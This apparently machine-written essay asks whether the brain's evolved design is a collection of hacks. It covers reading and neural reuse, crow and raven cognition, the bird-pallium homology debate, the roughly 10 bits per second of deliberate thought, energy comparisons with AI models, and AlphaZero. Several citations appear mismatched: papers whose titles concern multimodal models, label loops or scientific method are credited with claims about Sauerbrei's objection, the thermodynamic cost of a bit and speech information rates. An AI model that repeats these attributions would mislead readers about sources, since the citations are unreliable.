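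Recordings from neurons give better evidence of what primates inherited. In *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020) recorded from hundreds of neurons in macaques while the animals viewed letters, words and non-words they had not been trained on. The neurons were in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage that helps monkeys recognise objects.

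The team then tested whether a computer could tell words from non-words using the firing rates alone. The computer multiplied each neuron's rate by a weight learned from labelled examples, added the results and answered "word" if the total was above a threshold. This worked well with neurons from the inferior temporal cortex but not with those from V4, and the mistakes resembled the baboons'. Since nobody had trained the macaques, their inferior temporal cortex must already have carried this information about letters. A monkey would still have to learn to use it, as the computer did from the labelled examples.

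### Why children confuse b and d

The visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same object, which is called mirror invariance. This saves an animal from having to learn everything twice, since a leopard is dangerous whichever way it faces. But in the Latin alphabet, b and d are different letters even though they are mirror images. Children who mix them up are applying a rule that works for almost everything else they see, and they have to unlearn it for letters.

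*Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* suggests that literacy itself may break this symmetry, partly by making the brain's response to words stronger on one side. The change then seems to affect how people see other objects. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* introduces work in which Régine Kolinsky and Tânia Fernandes asked adults whether two pictures showed the same thing, whichever way it faced. Mirror reversal interfered with readers' judgements of familiar objects but hardly affected those of illiterate people.

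Confusing b with d is a real drawback of building reading on an old visual system, but it is a poor reason to call that system a hack. Mirror invariance, the tendency to treat mirror images as the same thing, is a useful inductive bias for an animal that has to recognise leopards facing either way. Engineers often deliberately build the same bias into image-recognition systems by adding mirrored copies of photographs to the training data, and they leave them out when the system has to read text. The confusion also comes partly from the alphabet, whose makers could have given b and d less similar shapes.

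### Is reuse a sign of a makeshift brain?

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, in *Neural reuse* (2010), argues that reading is one example of neural reuse, which the brain does all the time. In neural reuse, one region serves several functions, including some that arose long after the region did. In the original recycling hypothesis, the new skill competes with the old one for space. In Anderson's theory, a region can keep its old function while joining new networks, which fits the later results on faces and tools fairly well.

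Anderson reasoned that new abilities would often evolve more easily by reusing an existing circuit than by adding another. To test this, he collected 1,469 brain-scanning experiments on 11 kinds of task, including vision, movement, language, memory and reasoning. When he divided the cortex into 66 regions, the average region was active in about nine of the 11. Even with almost 1,000 smaller regions, 92 percent of those active in at least one experiment were active in two or more kinds of task, and the average was 4.3.

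Anderson also predicted that older regions would have more uses, because they have been available for longer. He used a region's position as a rough substitute for its age, treating those further back in the brain as older, and admitted that this was an oversimplification. Regions towards the back did have more uses, but the correlation was only about 0.4, so position accounted for about 17 percent of the variation. He also predicted that recently evolved functions would draw on more scattered regions, since useful old parts need not be adjacent. Language was the most scattered of the functions he compared, and attention the least.

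Brain scans measure reuse imprecisely. If the human cortex has 16 billion neurons, each of Anderson's smaller regions contains about 16 million on average, so two tasks could activate the same region while using different neurons in it. A region also counted as taking part in a kind of task if it was active in just one experiment. And activity does not prove that a task needs the region. The word area responds to faces and tools as well as words, but stimulating it disrupts reading without affecting people's ability to name faces and objects.

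Even if reuse is as common as Anderson thinks, that doesn't necessarily make the brain makeshift. Anderson and Finlay point out that few people would be surprised if a computer they had used only for writing could also edit pictures. But if an old video camera became a word processor when someone attached a keyboard, they would have to rethink what sort of machine it was. Likewise, a piece of visual cortex that can learn print, braille and an alphabet of houses must be a more general device than its evolutionary history suggests.

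The result is not obviously clumsy, either. Readers move their eyes three to five times a second, and Ghuman and colleagues report that the word area's preference for words peaks 200 to 250 milliseconds after a word appears. That is about fast enough to keep up with the eyes. A circuit that had evolved for reading might be faster or make b and d easier to learn, but nobody has one to compare it with.

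### Teaching an object-recognition network to read

Researchers can test recycling in artificial neural networks. *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* used networks designed to imitate the primate system for recognising objects, and trained them on the same letter strings as Grainger's baboons. The networks reproduced several of the baboons' results and developed internal codes for letters and their order.

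In 2021 Thomas Hannagan, Aakash Agrawal, Laurent Cohen and Stanislas Dehaene followed the human sequence more closely by training a network to classify pictures of objects before teaching it to recognise written words as well. After this second stage, some of its units responded mainly to words. Many of these responded to a particular letter at a particular distance from the start or end of a word, and others to pairs of letters. When the researchers disabled the word-selective units, the network lost much of its ability to read but could still recognise objects, rather like a patient with damage to the word area.

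So a system trained on objects can develop specialised units for letters through further learning, without evolving or inheriting a reading circuit. The network also matched the brain better when the researchers gave some units stronger connections to the word outputs, which supports the idea that links to language help determine where the word area forms. But the researchers chose those connections and supplied the correct answer for each training image. A child learns from far fewer examples and already knows how to talk. The researchers also modelled the network's layers on the primate visual system, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learner with a very different structure would develop the same kind of letter code.

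## Crows and parrots: similar abilities from a different brain

Birds are a harder test of whether a brain can produce the same abilities without the mammalian layout. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and they have no neocortex. The mammalian neocortex has six layers of neurons, while the matching part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists mostly of unlayered clumps of neurons.

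For the first half of the twentieth century, most anatomists thought birds lacked intelligence. They took much of bird behaviour to be reflex, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* recounts. Studies of live birds later made this hard to believe. An African grey parrot called Alex learned to count and identify objects, and researchers began giving crows and ravens the kinds of problems they had been giving apes.

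### Ravens with a tool, crows with stones

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University tested whether five ravens could prepare for a future event. The ravens first learned to open a puzzle box with a particular tool. The experimenters then took the box away. An hour later they offered each raven the tool along with several useless objects, and after another 15 minutes they brought the box back. The ravens picked the tool about 80 percent of the time. They did about as well with a token they could later swap for food, and they still chose well when the wait was 17 hours.

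Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues objected that a raven could do this without thinking about the future. During training, the tool had repeatedly led to food and the other objects had not. The tool could have gained value for the raven, just as the light did for the monkey waiting for juice, so the raven might pick it up for that reason alone. In 2018, Johan Lind simulated a learner that works this way and cannot plan, and it reproduced much of what the ravens did.

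Great apes have passed similar tests, which are open to the same objection. The ravens matched the apes, but this may only show that both learn well from rewards.

Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2014) gave six New Caledonian crows a problem from one of Aesop's fables. The crows, which had already learned to drop stones into tubes, had to raise a piece of food that was floating out of reach in a tube of water. They preferred a tube of water to a tube of sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a high water level to a low one. They failed when they had to choose between a wide tube and a narrow one. In another test, the food floated in a tube too narrow for the stones, and a hidden pipe connected that tube to one of two wider tubes nearby. Dropping stones into the connected tube would have raised the food, but the crows did not learn to prefer it.

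The simplest explanation is that a crow repeats whatever brings the food closer. This fits the successes, but it doesn't easily explain why crows failed with the hidden pipe, since stones in the correct tube brought the food closer there too. Perhaps the crows had some idea of how water behaves, and the hidden pipe contradicted it. In a 2017 reanalysis of experiments like these, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind argued that trial and error can explain both the successes and the failures, because animals tend to learn more slowly when the result of an action appears away from where they acted.

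Neither experiment proves that birds reason as people do. But even if the sceptics' explanations are right, the birds can learn flexibly about objects they never evolved to handle, which is much more than a reflex.

### How a small brain holds so many neurons

Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, helped explain how by using her cell-counting method on 28 bird species. The table compares some of their results with counts for primates.

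| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the pallium (birds) or cortex (primates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 8 g | 0.8 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion |
| Macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 6 to 7 billion |

A raven has slightly more of these neurons than a capuchin, in a brain about a quarter of the weight. Its neurons are packed more tightly, at roughly 150 million per gram compared with the capuchin's 70 million. It also has a larger share of its neurons in the pallium, about 55 percent, compared with 31 percent in the capuchin's cortex.

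Given these counts, it is unsurprising that ravens can perform as well as monkeys. But chimpanzees have about five times as many cortical neurons as a raven has in its pallium. If ravens really match chimpanzees across many tasks, neuron count can't be the whole explanation. It is also possible that the tests are too easy to reveal a difference between the two species.

The comparison bears on whether the primate brain is a hack, because at the raven's neuron density, a brain with a human's 86 billion neurons would weigh about 560 grams instead of 1,500. But small, tightly packed neurons may have fewer or shorter connections, and nobody knows whether the bird arrangement would still work with 40 times as many neurons. Unlike apes, birds also have a strong reason to save weight, because they fly.

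### Karten, Puelles and the origin of the circuit

In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the connections in pigeon brains. Much of a bird's pallium is a mass of neurons called the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR, and Karten found that its circuits resembled those of the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Karten concluded in 1969 that the circuits were homologous, meaning that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor.

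A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos instead of adults and reached the opposite conclusion. The neocortex grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium, but the DVR grows mainly from a lower part, which in mammals produces much of the amygdala and the cortex for smell. Puelles thought the two structures had evolved separately and come to resemble each other, a process called convergent evolution.

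Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 applied new methods to the dispute. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues), compared chicks, mice and geckos. The team, led by Fernando García-Moreno in the Basque Country, injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that form around the time of the injection keep the chemical, so the researchers could later see where neurons formed at a given time ended up.

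In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus formed first. In the mouse cortex, output neurons form first, followed by the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus and then those that combine signals. Birds also have a similar circuit in the hyperpallium, which looks like a better candidate for homology because it grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. But when a neuron formed there did not predict its function. In geckos, one circuit developed roughly in the mouse's order and another developed like the chick's DVR, although the team had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage.

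The team then compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, fell into groups containing both species. But four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, consisted almost entirely of cells from one species.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same split, based on far more cells. The preprint of this *Science* paper describes almost 92,000 cells from adult chickens and 142,000 from embryos, which the team compared with cells from mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had a counterpart in the mouse. So did some excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, as we would expect if the navigation system is as old as Murray and colleagues think.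 Most other excitatory neurons had diverged, though one type, for example, matched neurons in the claustrum, a thin sheet beneath the mammalian cortex.

Their strangest result was that some excitatory neurons in two regions of the adult chicken brain, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium (a large part of the DVR), are almost impossible to tell apart. The two regions grow from different parts of the embryo and at first contain different cells. Zaremba and colleagues found no sign that cells had moved from one region to the other. They suggest that the many new sights and sounds after hatching complete the change, which would resemble what happened in the rewired ferrets, but they did not test this.

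In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) compared enhancers, the DNA switches that regulate genes. They trained separate neural networks for chickens, mice and humans to identify a cell's type from the DNA sequences of its accessible enhancers. They then ran the mouse and human networks on chicken DNA. If the mouse network assigns a chicken enhancer to a certain cell type, the two species probably control that type in similar ways.

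The networks matched inhibitory neurons and supporting cells well across species. In one check, the team attached a chicken switch from the gene *FOXP2* to a gene for a glowing protein and put both into mouse brains. The protein appeared in the striatum, as the networks had predicted. Excitatory neurons matched less well. Their clearest link was between the chicken's mesopallium, a region that combines signals, and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Many of those deep-layer neurons send signals out of the cortex, which makes it harder to pair the two circuits by function.

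### Why the dispute continues

Specialists interpret these results differently. Maria Tosches of Columbia University, who wrote a commentary on the papers, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's view better. García-Moreno said both Puelles and Karten were right.

They differ partly over what counts as the same circuit. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit would keep developing in the same way, and they point to the cerebellum, which forms in a very similar order across these animals. They also note that nobody has found the three-part circuit in amphibians. But they concede that their methods can't definitively rule out homology. The common ancestor may already have had the circuit, and selection may have preserved it while the way it develops changed.

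The matching cells in the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium show that neurons can become alike without a shared origin in the embryo. The resemblance Karten saw between adult circuits is therefore weaker evidence of common ancestry than it seemed. The matching cells also weaken Puelles's argument, which relies on origins, because they show that a neuron's place of origin does not determine what it becomes.

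### What a thinking brain might need

On either reading, crows and parrots show that an animal can learn and solve problems flexibly without six layers of cortex, so an engineer has no reason to treat the layers as a requirement for those abilities. No bird has mastered language or mathematics, so birds can't show that the layers are unnecessary for everything people do, but nothing in these studies suggests that the layers are needed.

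If two lineages arrived separately at the same three-part circuit, any intelligent brain may need something like it. García-Moreno compares the case to pyramids, which people built independently in Egypt and South America because a tall pile of stone stands best in that shape. His team also simulated growing networks, adding neurons in the order they had measured in each species, and the chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity. But the connections were random and the networks performed no task, so the similarity is weak evidence that the circuit is the best one for thinking.

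Birds and mammals are also less independent than the pyramid builders, because they inherited the same inhibitory neurons, a thalamus and many of the same genes for building a brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of García-Moreno's co-authors, offers a better comparison: the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately but are both modified forelimbs. Someone who knew only birds and bats might conclude that flying requires an arm, but insects fly without one.

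The circuit also can't by itself explain why a raven outperforms a chicken. Geckos have it, and all three teams studied chickens rather than crows or parrots. The circuit may well be a good way to process sights and sounds.

The octopus is more distantly related to humans than birds are. Its last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small wormlike animal that lived more than 550 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and its brain has neither a pallium nor a thalamus. Yet octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from tanks. Surgical experiments in the 1950s showed that they rely heavily on the brain's vertical lobe to learn which objects to attack and which to avoid.

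Flexible behaviour in octopuses counts against the idea that such behaviour requires the vertebrate circuit. The evidence is weaker than for crows, because many of the best octopus stories are anecdotes and researchers have run fewer controlled tests to rule out simpler explanations. Octopuses, birds and mammals all have neurons, so comparing them can't show whether intelligence could run on anything else.

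## The speed and energy cost of human thought

Anatomy can show that a brain has an odd history, but judging whether it works badly requires measuring what it achieves. The human brain seems surprisingly slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and use information at about 10 bits per second, while their senses gather about a billion bits per second. However, other measurements show that parts of the nervous system work close to limits set by physics or statistics, and these are the best evidence against the idea that the brain is a collection of hacks.

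### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from 2^20, or about a million, which is why the game Twenty Questions works. An answer that you could have guessed carries less information. If p is the probability of each possible outcome, the average information is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

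A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time gives only 0.47 bits.

English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit of information on average, given the text before it, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 letters per word, that is 10 letters, or about 10 bits, per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of English.

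Zheng and Meister check whether the fingers are too slow for the brain using blindfolded speed-cubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In 2023 Tommy Cherry took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of study, when his fingers had little to do. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible positions, or roughly 2^65, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second.

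Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |

So "about 10" bits per second is a loose summary, and the rate also depends on what one counts. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds but about 13 for words.

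Zheng and Meister compare the rate of behaviour with the rate at which the eye's cones can transmit information. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, about 100 million times the rate of behaviour. That ratio alone is not evidence of bad design, because the comparison is a little unfair. The larger number is the cones' capacity, including a great deal that neighbouring cones duplicate, while the smaller one leaves out everything predictable. A brain that has to choose the next key to type should also ignore almost everything in view.

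### Why only one train of thought?

It is harder to explain why people can't follow several trains of thought at once. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and a guest at a party can follow only one conversation, a limit Zheng and Meister call "a deplorable bug, not a feature". Slow neurons don't explain these limits, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain them either. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic model of simple decisions that needed only 2,000 neurons, and AlexNet, an artificial network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 units, about as many as the neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex.

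Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought inherited the limit from circuits for navigation. An early sea animal following a smell towards food could be in only one place and move in only one direction, so it had no use for a brain that steered along several paths at once. If abstract thinking reuses those circuits to move through a space of ideas, it may have kept the same restriction. As support, they note that parts of the cerebellum, long known for its role in movement, connect with the prefrontal cortex. Memory champions also use imagined navigation when they picture themselves walking a familiar route and leaving the items they want to remember along the way.

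If this is right, thinking in series is both an exaptation and a case of path dependence, which makes it a good candidate for a hack. But the evidence is thin. Memory champions may use imagined routes simply because people remember places well. Any animal has to choose one action at a time, whatever its evolutionary history, so some serial stage is probably unavoidable. That doesn't explain why silent comparisons, such as those between chess moves, also have to go through that stage. Zheng and Meister admit that their proposal doesn't explain how the brain's circuits impose the limit.

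Making tea involves about 45 brief subtasks, each of which needs different information from the eyes and different movements. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister also suggests that the prefrontal cortex may need its complex circuits to switch so quickly between tasks. In that case, the billions of neurons behind those 10 bits are in use, and a brain that ran many trains of thought in parallel might need far more.

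### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised the main published objection. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that they accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that a count including processes such as walking could be much higher.

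Zheng and Meister deliberately exclude these movements because they count only differences that matter to the task. Pressing a key slightly harder, for example, doesn't add to the count. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) defends the low number on similar grounds. A skilled Rubik's Cube solver makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while practised movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube determine the details of each movement.

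Zheng and Meister also answer the objection that people learn a great deal without noticing. In a well-known experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly adapted. If the stripes narrowed the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to 40, the kittens needed only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information to learn the new range. This kind of unconscious learning needs very little information, but other kinds may need more.

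The estimate is therefore reasonably good for deliberate choices, but it is a poor measure of everything a brain does, so it is weak evidence that the whole brain is slow.

### Detecting light and combining the senses

The retina may have an awkward layout, but its rods are about as sensitive as a light detector can be. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the faintest flashes that people could see after sitting in the dark. A flash had to deliver 54 to 148 photons, or particles of light, to the front of the eye. They estimated that the rods absorbed only 5 to 14 of these, spread over about 500 rods. If 7 photons land at random on 500 rods, the chance that any rod gets two is only about 4 percent, so single rods must respond to single photons. In 1979 Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau confirmed this directly by recording from toad rods.

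Rods are close to ideal for detecting very faint light, because a rod can respond to a single photon and no detector can respond to less. But they are nearly useless in bright daylight, when people rely on their cones, and Hecht estimated that the eye as a whole wastes about nine photons in ten.

The brain can also come close to a statistical limit. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by looking at it, feeling it between finger and thumb, or both. The ridge was virtual, so the researchers could make it look slightly taller or shorter than it felt, and could add noise to the picture to make sight less reliable.

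If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, the most precise way to combine them is a weighted average. The weight on sight should be

w = (1/σₛ²) / (1/σₛ² + 1/σₜ²)

where σₛ is the typical error (the standard deviation) of sight and σₜ that of touch. Touch gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

Suppose a ridge looks 56 millimetres high, with a typical error of 1 millimetre, and feels 51 millimetres high, with a typical error of 2. The weight on sight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the best estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 millimetres. Its typical error is 0.89 millimetres, lower than for either sense alone. If noise in the picture raises the error of sight to 4 millimetres, the weight on sight drops to 0.2 and the best estimate becomes 52 millimetres.

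Ernst and Banks measured each person's precision with sight alone and touch alone, and used those measurements to predict their judgements with both. The predictions were close. People relied more on touch as the picture got noisier, by about the amount the formula gives, and they were more precise with both senses than with either one.

This skill takes years to develop. In a similar 2008 experiment, Monica Gori and colleagues found that children under about eight let one sense dominate instead of combining the two efficiently. So a brain can reach a near-optimal rule through development and experience, even if its parts have a messy evolutionary history. AI models don't automatically follow the rule either. When Xie and Alanwar gave six models conflicting images and text, the models adjusted how much they relied on each in the right direction, but only by 11 to 82 percent of the ideal amount.

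### Wiring and the price of a spike

The brain's connections also use energy. *Evolution of the human brain* gives their total length as more than 100,000 kilometres. Xie and Alanwar report an estimate that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, so one would expect natural selection to favour shorter connections where possible.

In 1994 Christopher Cherniak tested whether the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* are arranged to use as little wiring as possible. The worm's main clusters of neurons can be treated as 11 components in a row, which can be arranged in 11 × 10 × 9 × ... × 1, or about 40 million, ways. Cherniak had a computer check them all and found that the worm's actual arrangement used the least wiring.

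In 2006 Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag rearranged the worm's individual neurons in a simulation and found layouts that used 48 percent less wire. Rearranging areas of the macaque cortex saved 32 percent. But the long connections in the real layouts let signals reach their targets in fewer steps, so a brain that used the least possible wire might react more slowly.

"Optimal" means best for a stated goal under stated limits. The layout of the macaque cortex is wasteful if the only goal is to minimize wiring, but it may be close to the best if quick communication also matters. Almost any design is optimal for some goal, so it is easy to cheat by choosing the goal afterwards. Ernst and Banks avoided this by fixing the rule first and then measuring whether people followed it.

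A neuron produces a spike, the brief electrical pulse it sends down its fibre, by letting in sodium ions and then letting out potassium ions. If the two flows overlap, they partly cancel, and the cell has to use extra energy to pump the ions back. Early work on the giant nerve fibre of the squid suggested that a spike takes about four times the theoretical minimum energy. But in 2009 Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger found that some fibres in the rat hippocampus use only about 1.3 times the minimum.

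That minimum assumes that a cell signals with ions, but physics permits signals that use far less energy. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a blowfly uses about 5 × 10^−14 joules for each bit of visual information, roughly 17 million times as much. Neurons can therefore be nearly as efficient as cells can be and still use far more energy than physics requires.

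### What a machine can escape

A machine doesn't have to be made of cells, so several of the brain's limits apply to it loosely or not at all.

| Limit | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull, which has to fit through a birth canal | Can fill a building |
| Power supply | About 20 watts, from food | As much as its owner can buy and cool |
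| Copying | People have to teach one another | Engineers can copy a trained model exactly |
| Working hours | Needs sleep | Can run day and night, apart from repairs |

A brain's size and speed depend on each other. A fast nerve fibre takes about 1.5 milliseconds to carry a signal 15 centimetres across the brain. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres. A much larger brain would have longer delays or need thicker, faster fibres, and a fibre twice as fast takes up about four times the space. Jiang notes that mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume but have much the same rhythms, perhaps because a few very thick fibres make up for the distance.

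Chip designers also try to keep connections short, because fetching a number from a distant memory chip usually takes far more energy than multiplying it.

### Twenty watts

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour a day. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* says a live conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power. It suggests that the brain uses less because neurons in the cortex fire rarely, perhaps once every ten seconds on average, and because the brain tolerates errors. Up to 90 percent of spikes can fail to release any signalling chemical at a synapse, while computers use energy to ensure that a 0 is never mistaken for a 1.

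The machine does much better on energy per answer. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so anyone who takes longer to write a reply uses more brain energy than Gemini would have used. The two comparisons probably differ so much because one set of chips can serve many users at once, and the per-answer figure divides the power among them. Google's figure is for a typical prompt, and a model that works on a task for hours uses far more.

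The machine looks worse when we compare the energy used for training. Meta's documentation for its Llama 4 models (2025) lists 7.38 million hours of training on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours before cooling. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in its first 30 years. Training these models therefore took about as much energy as 1,000 brains use in that time, and newer flagship models may well have taken more.

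But those 30 years educate one person, while a company can train a model once and let millions of people use it. A brain also needs a body, which brings the total to about 100 watts at rest, not counting the energy used to grow food. The figures also leave out the energy used over the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that shaped the brain every child starts with. In the brain's favor, only a small part of its 20 watts goes into a conversation. The figures are therefore a poor guide to which design is better, whatever they suggest about when AGI might arrive.

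### Do the brain's trade-offs bind machines?

If natural selection has already pushed the brain close to its limits, perhaps no machine can do much better. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued along these lines that nothing can be good at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel added that specialists will therefore always beat a generalist. A blogger replies to both in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*.

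The blogger points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what Hoel's trade-offs would predict. This is weaker evidence against the trade-offs than it seems, because abilities could rise together across people while competing for space and energy within each brain. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, although each of them still has to divide a budget between the two.

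The blogger argues more convincingly that many of the brain's trade-offs come from biology. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous. Neurons can't shrink much further, because in a very small cell the random opening of a few ion channels can set off a false signal. Computers don't have these limits. Human brains also devote much of their capacity to running a body and getting along with other people, and an engineer could use that capacity for something else.

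Other trade-offs come from mathematics, so no design can escape them. A reader of the blog gives the example of sorting. A list of 1,000 items has 1000! possible orders, or about 2^8,529. Each comparison of two items yields at most 1 bit, so any method that works by comparing pairs will sometimes need at least 8,530 comparisons, whether a person or a computer does the sorting. The formula for combining sight and touch sets a similar limit, because a machine with the same two measurements and no other information can't beat the best weighted average, though it might have better sensors.

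Kelly and Hoel would need to show that the trade-offs between human abilities are mostly of this mathematical kind, and the general rule they cite doesn't establish that. A brain running on 20 watts may have to take resources from one ability to improve another, while an engineer can often add more chips and keep both. A general system can also hand a task to a specialised program, just as a person uses a calculator. Hoel is right that generality has drawbacks, though. A large model that can handle almost any question is slower and more expensive to run than a small one, so AI companies sell smaller models for routine work.

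## AI systems trained without the brain's inherited parts

Engineers can drop the brain's inherited subsystems along with its limits on size and power, as they did with AlphaZero and large language models. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Large language models learn mainly from text and can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Both use artificial neural networks, which borrow the brain's general idea of many simple connected units, but engineers did not build copies of the basal ganglia, the hippocampus or the face area into either.

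### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

Older chess programs contained a lot of human chess knowledge. Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, judged positions by features that experts had chosen, such as king safety and pawn structure. It could also use a book of openings and a table of perfect moves for endgames with few pieces. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that used a neural network instead of the expert features, and a more general kind of search.

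The network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A tree search then looks ahead. During training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has seldom tried. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new probability π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

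l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and the sum covers all possible moves. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, and predicts a result of 0.2. The search looks further ahead and starts 200 simulations with A and 600 with B, so π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The program wins the game, so the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 0.81, and would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. Training therefore slightly raises the network's predicted result for the position and the probability it gives B. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can produce better targets.

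AlphaZero learned chess without human games by playing 44 million games against itself, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years. Training took only nine hours because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. During training, AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human openings by itself. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Critics thought the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but in a longer match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

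Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they did supply. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board and gave the program the complete rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move. They also used the typical number of legal moves to decide how much randomness to add during training, and ended very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

### The bitter lesson and Marcus's objection

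Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal difference learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this kind of success follows a pattern. He says AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a general method that uses far more computing power overtakes the hand-built one. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, speech researchers who relied on statistics and more computation did better than those who used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

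Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for finding things out, above all search and learning. He argues against building in ideas about space, objects or other minds, because the world's complexity is endless.

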